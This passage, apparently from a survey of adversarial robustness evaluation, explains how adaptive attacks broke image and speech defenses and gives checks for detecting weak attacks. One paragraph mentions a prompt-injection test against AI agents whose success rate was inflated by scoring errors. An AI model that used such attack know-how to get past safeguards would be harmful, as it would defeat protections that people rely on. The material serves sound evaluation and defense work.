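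Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed nearly the same attack. They matched the average scores of a whole class, with and without noise, instead of the scores of one image. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their images, compared with 49% to 88% for noise-averaged attacks with a conventional loss, depending on the amount of noise.

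Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defense. They trained a new detector on images from their own attack, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they included this detector in the attack's objective, it caught only 1.7%. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the detector still caught only 2.9%. They concluded that statistics of the class scores cannot reveal adversarial examples, which is a somewhat broader claim than their experiments on one ordinary network and one dataset support. Matching another class's scores is hard on adversarially trained networks, so Tramèr and colleagues think logit matching would probably fail if the detector were combined with such a network.

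Feature matching also simplified the attack on a much more complicated defense, the generative classifier. For each possible label, this defense encodes the image as ten random vectors and tries to rebuild the image and the label from each one. The label's score combines the error in the rebuilt image, the error in the rebuilt label, and two log-probabilities of the random vector. A detector then rejects images whose label probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. In the original evaluation, standard attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero even at a perturbation budget of 0.5 on MNIST.

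An attack that tried thousands of random perturbations cut MNIST accuracy below 50% because the classifier was random. It misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image without changing it until the classifier made a mistake.

To find adversarial examples more reliably, Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms across labels and found that only the error in the rebuilt label varied much. Running PGD on that term alone, with 100 random vectors instead of ten, reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although the attack ignored the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

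Adding the detector's statistic to the objective was slow and did not work. Matching the rebuilt label scores to those of a real image from another class succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images. The attackers then found an easier target in the features that a standard pretrained network extracts from each image, which are the only input to the CIFAR-10 version of the defense. Matching these features to those of a real image from another class succeeded on every image, and the attackers no longer had to deal with the random vectors, the four terms or the detector.

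On MNIST, each adversarial example worked about 90% of the time. The classifier also failed on about 10% of clean images, so its randomness may explain the attack's failures. When the random draws were fixed, an attack succeeded every time by optimizing the label term and stopping as soon as the image also passed the detector.

### Aiming at one wrong label at a time

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains a separate detector for each class. The frog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to natural images of frogs and low scores to images of other things, even after an attacker has altered those other images to raise their scores. In the integrated version of the defense, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it.

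Yin and colleagues designed an adaptive attack with some care. They began with a combined loss from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, but the search got stuck, with the classifier's answer flipping back and forth while the detectors kept rejecting the image. They replaced it with an objective in two stages. Written as a quantity to maximize, with $m$ for the classifier's margin, as defined above, and $h_i$ for the score of detector $i$, it is

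$$J(x')=\begin{cases} m(x') & \text{while } m(x')\le 0\\[2pt] \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{once } m(x')>0\end{cases}$$

The attack first fools the classifier and then raises the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. But the defense uses only the detector for the label the classifier chose. Suppose the classifier labels the truck "frog", the frog detector gives −3, the deer detector gives 1, and an image needs a score of 2 to pass. The attack may use its remaining budget to raise the deer score, and therefore the objective, from 1 to 5, but the defense still rejects the image.

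An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current answer. If that answer then changes from "frog" to "deer", however, the work on the frog detector is wasted. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by fixing a target label $t$ from the start. With $m_t$ for the target's lead over the highest-scoring other label in the classifier, their objective is

$$J_t(x')=\begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{while } m_t(x')<\kappa\\[2pt] h_t(x') & \text{once } m_t(x')\ge\kappa\end{cases}$$

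The small constant $\kappa$ makes the classifier's mistake less fragile. Because the defense ignores the classifier's confidence, the attack stops trying to increase the target label's lead once it reaches $\kappa$ and uses the rest of the budget against the target's detector.

One evaluation ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Such a multi-targeted attack takes nine times as much compute as a single run, but a targeted objective is often easier to write correctly than an untargeted one.

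The other version of the defense, called generative, has no separate classifier. It chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The original attack maximized $\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x')$, the highest score among the wrong labels. An attacker can raise this value without bringing the defense any closer to a mistake. For example, if the truck and frog scores for an image of a truck go from 6 and 2 to 10 and 6, the objective rises by 4 but the defense still labels the image "truck".

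Maximizing the margin between detector scores can also fail, because an attack can widen the margin by lowering the truck score while the frog score stays below the threshold. This may be why Yin and colleagues found a margin loss much less effective when they attacked the detectors. The replacement attack first raises the target's margin over the other detectors until the target's score is the highest, then raises the target's own score. It reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, again at 5% false positives.

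That is lower than standard adversarial training achieves. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the training procedure is the cause, because it trains the frog detector to give altered trucks a low score but never trains the truck detector to give them a high one. Neither version's accuracy fell to zero, so some of the robustness may be real.

Targeting each label in turn also broke a defense called Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy, which changes the training loss. Its network maps an image to features $g(x)$, and each class has a fixed center $\mu_i$ in feature space. Training moves each image's features toward the center of its class, and the classifier picks the label with the nearest center.

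The original paper did not include an adaptive attack. It treated the negative distances to the centers as class scores, converted them to probabilities and ran standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss. The highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A score gap of 200 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

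This reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, and they tried the old remedy of dividing the scores by a constant. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. Rescaling does not change which label wins, so the fact that it helped at all suggested that the loss was at fault. They then dropped the probabilities and directly minimized

$$\lVert g(x')-\mu_i\rVert_2^2$$

for each wrong label $i$. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original paper contains a good deal of theory about where the centers should lie, but the attackers needed only the rule for choosing a label.

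### Using fewer loss terms

Turning a Weakness into a Strength presents a detector based on two properties of natural images. Random noise barely changes the classifier's predictions on them, and PGD can turn them into adversarial examples in a few steps. The defense rejects an image if noise changes the class probabilities too much or if PGD needs too many steps. An earlier defense used only the noise test, and attackers beat it with high-confidence adversarial examples. The step count stops those because a high-confidence image lies far from the decision boundary, so PGD needs many steps to cross it.

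The defense's original evaluation used an adaptive attack that summed four losses. One fooled the classifier, another kept the prediction stable under noise, and the other two tried to keep the image close to the decision boundary, using the loss after one further gradient step. Only the first loss had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this loss dominated the others. The last two also had no usable gradient, so the attack relied on BPDA, which works only when a function is almost differentiable.

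In the published results, PGD at a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a margin loss. The two normally differ by a few points, so the gap was another sign of a problem. The code used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient can shrink from about 1 to less than $10^{-5}$ as the classifier becomes more confident, so the attack hardly changed inputs the classifier was confident about. The defense itself ran the same code to count PGD steps, and would probably have worked better with the standard version.

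Tramèr and colleagues decided not to combine the requirements in a loss at all. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$, and then looked along the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$$

Every image on this line is within the budget because $x'$ is. Near $x'$, the prediction is stable but the boundary is too far away. Close to the boundary, the prediction is too sensitive to noise. In between, there is often an image that passes both tests.

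Trying 1,000 evenly spaced blends took several minutes per image, because the detector runs PGD on each blend, and this method sometimes missed a very narrow gap. A binary search was faster and more precise. If a blend passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, the search moves toward the boundary. If it is close enough but too sensitive to noise, the search moves away from it. If it fails both tests, the attacker generates a new $x'$ and starts again. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

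An attack can work by optimizing a sum of losses if the terms don't conflict. The Temporal Dependency defense protects speech recognition by transcribing the opening part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. It rejects the recording if the two differ too much. In the version that is hardest to attack, the opening part ends at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through the recording.

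The defense's inventors tried three adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues thought one of them was almost right. Its loss function had one term for the full transcript and another for the opening. But the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. An attack without a limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original speech.

Tramèr and colleagues implemented the attack from its description. If the attacker wants the system to transcribe a recording as "open the door", the loss term for the recording's opening should target the start of that phrase, such as "open t". If it instead targets the start of the system's current transcription, the two loss terms conflict. The researchers applied the loss with cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and found that the result also held for cuts in between.

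The attack produced the chosen phrase and passed the detector every time. The median change was 46 levels on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the defense. The attackers had thought the two terms might need separate weights, but one weight was enough. The defense's inventors did not release their attack code, so outsiders could not determine why their own attack had failed.

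### Dummy classes

A standard objective still misled evaluators in a recent case. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a "dummy" twin. During training, the network learns to put ordinary trucks in the truck class and adversarially altered trucks mainly in the dummy truck class. At test time, the defense converts "dummy truck" back to "truck". Adding the method to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

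AutoAttack, like most attacks, tries to put any other class ahead of the correct one. With $K$ real classes, and $y+K$ as the dummy twin of $y$, Yu and colleagues compare that goal with what an attacker really needs:

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i<0\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\max(z_y,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0$$

If the scores are 2 for "truck", 6 for "dummy truck" and 3 for "frog", the attack has met its usual goal, but the defense still outputs "truck" because it treats "dummy truck" as "truck". Training has made the dummy twin the easiest class to reach, so the usual objective pushes the attack toward it. The attack should instead optimize the ordinary margin after merging each class with its twin.

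Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who might try to avoid the dummy classes, but they assumed this attacker has the whole network and not the table that pairs each dummy with its real class. Their reason was that the translation happens outside the network and a defender could shuffle the order. But the table is part of the defense, so an adaptive evaluation should assume the attacker knows it. The table would also be hard to hide, since anyone with the network can attack a few images of trucks and see which dummy class they land in.

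They also ran a targeted attack with one randomly chosen target per image. Accuracy was 70% under this attack and 65.10% under the untargeted version, and they concluded that choosing targets did not help an attacker. But a random target is often hard to reach, and a multi-targeted attack would have tried every target.

The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA), which Yu and colleagues built for this defense, pushes down the real class and its twin together:

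$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,L(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\tilde z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\tilde z$ is the scores divided by the gap between the top two, which prevents rounding errors in the gradient. The weight $\alpha$ shifts the attack's effort toward whichever of the two classes is ahead, and $c$ sets how sharply it shifts. A nearly all-or-nothing switch follows the true condition more closely, but a smoother one gave a stronger attack. An objective also has to be easy to optimize, so some departure from strict consistency can be worthwhile. The attack on EMPIR also succeeded with a simple average that did not quite match the majority vote.

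DAWA reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. After 100 steps, DAWA had reduced it to 32.01%, and a multi-targeted version with 1,000 steps reached the 29.52% reported earlier. The same network design with adversarial training alone kept 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, whose objective is appropriate when there are no dummy classes. Adding dummy classes apparently made the network considerably less robust.

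## Checking that the attack itself works

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is too weak to find adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because the evaluator made a correctable mistake in running them. Evaluators can detect many of these mistakes from the results, because some outcomes are impossible when an attack works well.

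### Seven checks, in order

An evaluator can start by comparing a one-step attack, FGSM, with an iterative one, PGD. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then keep refining the image, so it should reduce the model's accuracy further. If FGSM does better, Athalye and colleagues suspect that PGD is stuck at a local optimum. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. In a working attack, the loss moves fairly steadily in the attacker's favor. If it jumps around, a smaller step size may help.

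A larger budget should never raise a defense's accuracy, because every image that an attacker may submit with a budget of 8 levels is also allowed at 16. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found a ballot classifier whose accuracy did rise with a larger budget and traced the problem to floating-point arithmetic. The trained models were often so confident that their two outputs were exactly 1 and 0.

An evaluator can also force the results to obey the rule by carrying over the best image found at each smaller budget. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, does this but also keeps the separate runs. In those runs, the attack's loss rose steadily with the budget in only 35 of 40 cases. Carrying images over prevents the loss from falling as the budget grows, so only the separate runs can reveal a faulty search.

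With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with one of a frog. *Keep It Real* ran 400 steps of PGD with a large budget against its compression defenses, and all but one of the defenses failed. Against the remaining defense, random noise worked about as well as the gradient.

Next, the evaluator compares the white-box attack with attacks that have less information. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack needs improvement. Average success rates can hide failures on individual images, so Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. They also suggest running random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random changes to each. If random search finds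 an adversarial example where PGD found none, the PGD attack needs improvement. These comparisons often fail to reveal a weak white-box attack on a randomized defense, because gradient-free attacks work poorly against randomness.

An adaptive attack should beat an oblivious one. If it doesn't, the adaptation has probably failed, as in two of the papers that Croce and colleagues re-examined. Researchers can test a new attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a deliberately vulnerable model.

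Doubling the number of attack iterations should not change the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged, and the evaluator should keep doubling. This check is only useful after the others, because an attack whose gradients are all zero also gives the same result with twice as many iterations.

Finally, the evaluator turns off parts of the defense. If a defense relies on random numbers, the attack should succeed when the evaluator fixes those numbers, and succeed less often as the randomness is restored. The attack should also succeed on a similar model without the defense. If that model still seems robust, a component that was not meant to provide security may be blocking the attack.

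### Diagnosing a bad evaluation

Suppose a defense adds random noise to each image and then cleans it with a denoising program before classifying it. These results are invented.

| Attack | Budget (levels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% |
| FGSM | 8 | 52% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8 | 61% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8 | 61% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 16 | 63% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 128 | 58% |
| Square (gradient-free) | 8 | 41% |
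| 100,000 random changes per image | 8 | 74% |
| PGD, 20 steps, noise fixed | 8 | 60% |
| PGD, 20 steps, noise and denoiser removed | 8 | 0% |

FGSM and Square both beat PGD, so PGD is not using its access to the model well. Accuracy should not rise when the perturbation budget doubles, because the same images are still allowed, but it goes from 61% to 63%. Accuracy is still 58% at a budget of 128 levels, which is enough to turn every picture gray and should reduce it to about 10% or less. Random search does worse than PGD, as it should. Doubling the number of steps makes no difference, but given the other warnings, this probably means that the search is stuck rather than converged.

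The last two rows show that PGD works on the bare classifier, so its code is probably correct, and that holding the noise fixed makes little difference. The denoiser is therefore the most likely source of the fault. The evaluator should try BPDA with an approximation of the denoiser's gradient, then average over the noise once that attack works. Until then, the only safe conclusion is that robust accuracy is at most 41%. It may be lower if PGD or FGSM fools some of the images that Square did not.

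### Why passing proves little

Five of these checks come from a list of warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, unbounded attacks that fail, random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks don't, and larger perturbation budgets that don't increase the attack's success. They cautioned that the list might miss some cases of gradient masking, but other researchers began to treat a defense with none of the five signs as free of it.

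*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that had done this and gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, in amounts learned during training. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs at a budget of 4/255. Under 10-step PGD, a network with noise on its weights kept 60.60% accuracy, while the same design without noise kept 50.94%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. In all 16 versions they tried, across two network designs and two budgets, the noise appeared to help against ordinary PGD but made the network less robust against PGD with EOT.

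Researchers still use the list as a pass-or-fail test. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defense "passes all checks". The paper counts one of the five items as passed because FGSM and PGD still fool the network, but an attack can succeed on some images and miss adversarial examples on many others.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) also concludes from a single check that its defense's robustness is genuine. Two black-box attacks succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, about as often as the gradient attacks or less often. But two kinds of attack can also give similar results because both are weak. The defense reduces bit depth, a form of rounding that can hide small changes both from an attacker who follows gradients and from one who only sends queries.

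*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that checklists give mostly yes-or-no answers and don't explain what is wrong with the loss. It proposes measuring how much gradient masking a network has. *DRIFT* (2025) uses a graded test of this kind, which checks whether the computed gradient correctly predicts a small change in the loss. For a random direction $v$ and a small step $\eta$, it compares

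$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x,y)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\frac{L(x+\eta v,y)-L(x-\eta v,y)}{2\eta}$$

The two differed little at step sizes of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge. This is good evidence against missing or badly computed gradients, but only close to the image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a 224-by-224 photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to about 12, more than a thousand times the largest step in the test.

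### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates the search for mistakes in an attack. Its software monitors a gradient attack as it runs and checks for six problems, each with its own remedy.

| Indicator | It fires when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
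| 2. Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT, or averaging over nearby images |
| 3. Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not adversarial | Return the best image found |
| 4. Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
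| 5. Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model used by the attack but not the real defense | A loss or substitute that covers the whole defense |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget | A different loss |

Two of the rules need a formula. For unstable predictions, the software computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_s$ at $s=100$ random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001, and then

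$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

The indicator fires if $V(x)\ge 0.1$. Pintor and colleagues chose this threshold after finding average values above 0.4 for the two defenses with noisy gradients and about 0.03 or less for the rest. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups. They preferred a low one because missing a flawed evaluation is worse than a false alarm.

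For incomplete optimization, the attack minimizes its loss, and $\hat L^{(i)}$ is the lowest value reached by step $i$. With $n$ steps in total and $k=10$,

$$D(x)=\frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

If the best loss starts at 5, reaches 1.2 ten steps before the end and finishes at 1, then $D(x)=0.2/4=5\%$, and the attack should run for longer. For an attack with only ten steps, $D(x)$ is always 100% if the attack makes any progress, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

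The evaluator computes indicators 1 and 2 on ten images before running the full attack, since running it with bad gradients would waste time. After the attack, the evaluator checks indicators 3, 4 and 5, applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has been triggered, the evaluator tries the unconstrained attack on ten images. For indicators 1, 2 and 6, one affected image is enough to report a problem.

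Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defenses, using 100 test images for each. They first ran an evaluation like the original, then applied the remedies.

| Defense | Indicators that fired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
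| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a layer that misleads gradients | 1, 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

Nobody had broken Deep Neural Rejection before Pintor and colleagues did. It gives the classifier an extra class for suspicious inputs, and the original attack sometimes got trapped in that class. They already knew that the evaluations of the other six defenses were wrong, so the results are better evidence that the indicators can explain known failures than that they can find new ones. As a control, they also tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, which kept 0% and 48% accuracy under attack, and no indicator fired on either.

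An evaluator should keep checking an attack even after it causes a large drop in accuracy, as the result for k-Winners-Take-All shows. This defense's class scores jump after tiny changes to the image. Indicators 4 and 6 still fired when accuracy had fallen to 9%, and the attack could still improve, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the defense's accuracy to below 1%. In the original evaluation, the attack had found adversarial examples for 23% of the images but discarded them, a failure called silent success.

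Silent success is an easy mistake to make because common tools had it built in. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four of the most widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image instead of the best one, so any defense tested with that code may have looked more robust than it was. Outside image classification, the same fault affected 12% of the programs in an attack on a Windows malware detector.

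### Alarms on well-regarded models

Pintor and colleagues then examined six robust image classifiers from leading venues, most of them listed on a public leaderboard. They used two versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The sixth indicator fired on every model. Five models kept 47% to 65% accuracy at 8/255, and the attack without a budget failed on two to five of the ten images for each. The other model, trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, kept 90% accuracy, and the attack without a budget failed on all ten images. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

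If an attack fails even when the attacker may submit any image, the search must have got stuck, because an adversarial example certainly exists. *Keep It Real* makes the reverse argument, that a defense which fails at large budgets is more likely to be truly robust at small ones.

Both arguments assume that a search behaves about the same near the original image and far from it. This may not hold after adversarial training, which shapes the network's behavior only within the training budget. A search might work well for changes of up to 8 levels but fail on the unfamiliar images beyond that. For one such network, Mądry and colleagues found that restarts within the budget ended at very similar losses, which suggests that the search works there. The network in the control group shows that adversarial training does not always set off the alarm.

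Pintor and colleagues did not follow up the alarms with stronger attacks on the six models, so they did not lower any of the accuracies. The alarms are a good reason to try other losses on these models, especially the one with 90% accuracy, but weak evidence that the other five figures are far wrong.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators detect signs of failure in an attack that has already run. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. Their binarization test changes the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the original attack finds one. The test works as follows for the truck image and a budget of 8 levels.

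1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. These layers, the feature extractor, turn an image into the features that the last layer uses to choose a label.
2. Make 999 random variations of the truck that change each color value by less than 95% of the budget, or 7.6 levels. Together with the original, they form the "inner" class.
3. Make one more variation that moves every value by exactly 8 levels, up or down at random. This is the planted adversarial example.
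4. Run all 1,001 images through the feature extractor and train a new linear layer to separate the planted image from the rest. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this photograph.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original network's, because very large or small scores defeat some weak attacks. Then move the dividing line close to the planted image, which makes the test harder.
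6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered truck. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget on the planted image's side of the line.
7. Run a random attack as well, with roughly as many tries as the original attack has steps.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 95%. An attack that fails this test may also have missed adversarial examples in the real defense. Like an error in a proof, a failure undermines the evidence for the robustness claim without showing that the claim is false.

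The random attack shows whether the test is hard enough. If random changes succeed 80% of the time, PGD scoring 95% is little evidence that PGD works well. But a test can also be too hard, if the planted image is harder to find than the adversarial examples in the real model. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, then comparing the attack with random search. Because evaluators adjust the test to their own attack, a pass is informative only if random search does much worse.

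Results on one defense show that the test can separate strong attacks from weak ones. The original PGD attack left the defense with 32.32% accuracy, AutoPGD with 8.16%, and the FAB attack with 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell, while FAB still succeeded every time.

### Testing attacks on detectors

In the regular test for a defense with a detector, the evaluator redraws the planted image until the detector accepts it. But if the detector accepts almost every image in this artificial problem, an attack that ignores the detector can pass.

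The inverted test closes this gap by reversing the detector's outputs. The detector now flags the planted image, and the attack must find an image that changes the classifier's output and is flagged. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but should rarely pass both. For attacks that imitate a real image from another class, the evaluator also supplies suitable images from outside the perturbation budget.

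### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, three of which used detectors. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

One of the two defenses trained a network with guidance from a "teacher" model. Its original attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified classifiers. The code had left the network's batch normalization layers unfrozen. These layers rescale the network's internal values using averages that should stay fixed after training, so the model was changing while the attack ran. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 100% on the test and cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

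The other, a detector called ML-LOO, had been tested with an attack that ignored the detector. It scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a feature-matching attack like the one used on *The Odds are Odd*. The new attack scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. For one defense, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time even with ten times as many inner images, so the test was too easy. The other evaluation was of EMPIR, the ensemble of low-precision networks. Its attack pushed images away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The binarization test can't detect this error because the new classifier is always right about the unaltered image, so the two labels are the same.

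Four attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses they targeted. An attack can refute a robustness claim and still miss many adversarial examples. The test matters most when an attack fails to break a defense, because that failure is then the evidence that the defense is robust.

### What the tests miss, and who uses them

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may exist even if no indicator fires. Their software checks for known failures, but it can't design a better loss or substitute model when indicator 5 or 6 shows that one is needed. Zimmermann and colleagues' test depends on how closely the modified model resembles the real one. The test replaces the last layer, so it can hide a problem in how the defense chooses labels. The dummy-class defense that Yu and colleagues broke is a likely example, because a plain two-class version of the test would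 remove the dummy classes that cause ordinary attacks to aim at the wrong target.

Some researchers have adopted the newer tools. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) ran the six indicators to check its PGD results, along with AutoAttack. But the 2025 and 2026 papers described above mostly relied on versions of the older sanity checks when they discussed gradient masking. These papers are too few to show what the whole field does.

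*When Normalization Selects the Sign* makes no robustness claim for a model that fails any such check, which is a good rule. It requires that PGD succeed at a very large budget, do at least as well as a gradient-free attack, and beat a random change, and that the loss never fall as the budget grows. All 50 of its evaluations passed. However, it checked only one image in each, and it tested whether the loss falls using the carried-over curve, which cannot fall.

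### Faults in attack code

An evaluator who chooses the right attack can still use a weak implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and the original code. The attacks ran on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, mostly with default settings, and each was allowed 2,000 passes through the model per image. The benchmark's software counted the passes and saved the best adversarial example each attack found, even if the attack failed to return it.

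They scored each attack against the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. Let $\rho$ be the model's clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best results bring accuracy to zero, and $A$ the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, up to $\epsilon_0$. The score, called optimality, is

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

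Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ is 10 levels, so $\rho\,\epsilon_0=9$. If the best results give an area of 3 and the tested attack gives 4.5, its optimality is $(9-4.5)/(9-3)=75\%$. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%. No attack averaged 100% across the models, which supports running several attacks and combining their results.

The same attack could score very differently in different implementations. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the changes to all the pixel values, AutoPGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. By default, ART started the search from five random points instead of one, and it used up its limit of 2,000 passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap is therefore partly due to that limit and would probably be smaller with more computing time.

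An attack's original code is sometimes a riskier choice than a later implementation. On ImageNet with $\ell_\infty$, AutoPGD scored 97% in a library called AdvLib but 39.1% in its original code, probably because the two use different default losses. Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed in certain cases, but a crash is less dangerous than a weak result because the evaluator notices it.

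Their results also show that the unbounded check is useful for testing code. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the change, though the same method, given starting images from PGD, had completed the attack on Ensemble Diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the audit, advises evaluators to inspect an attack's code before using it, since small differences such as the number of restarts can change how robust a model appears.

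Faulty code can also make an attack look stronger than it is, as it did in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger error in a test of prompt injection against AI agents. An earlier version of the test reported a 62.8% success rate against a small Llama model, but much of that figure came from scoring errors and from instructions that never reached the model. After the corrections, the hidden instructions reached the model in 41 of 43 attacks, and it followed them in none.

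## What a failed attack does and does not show

One adversarial example proves that a classifier is not robust on an image, and anyone can check the example by running the classifier on it once. A failed attack provides no such proof that the classifier is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a classifier labels 870 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly. An attack fools it on 400 of them. For another 250, a mathematical analysis proves that no change within the budget can alter the label. For the remaining 220, nobody has either an adversarial example or a proof. True robust accuracy then lies between 25% and 47%:

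$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

A better attack can only lower the upper bound on a defense's robust accuracy, while a better proof can only raise the lower bound. Most defenses come with no proof, so their lower bound is zero. If a defense keeps 47% accuracy under the attacks tried, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 47%. A paper that reports 47% as the defense's robust accuracy is treating an upper bound as a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues accept this only after the defense's inventors have tried as hard as they can to break it and failed.

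### The evaluation as a proof

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Their example is a purported proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A skeptic could refute the conjecture by finding a fast algorithm for one of the hardest such problems, but it is far easier to point out an error on line 9, which is enough to reject the proof.

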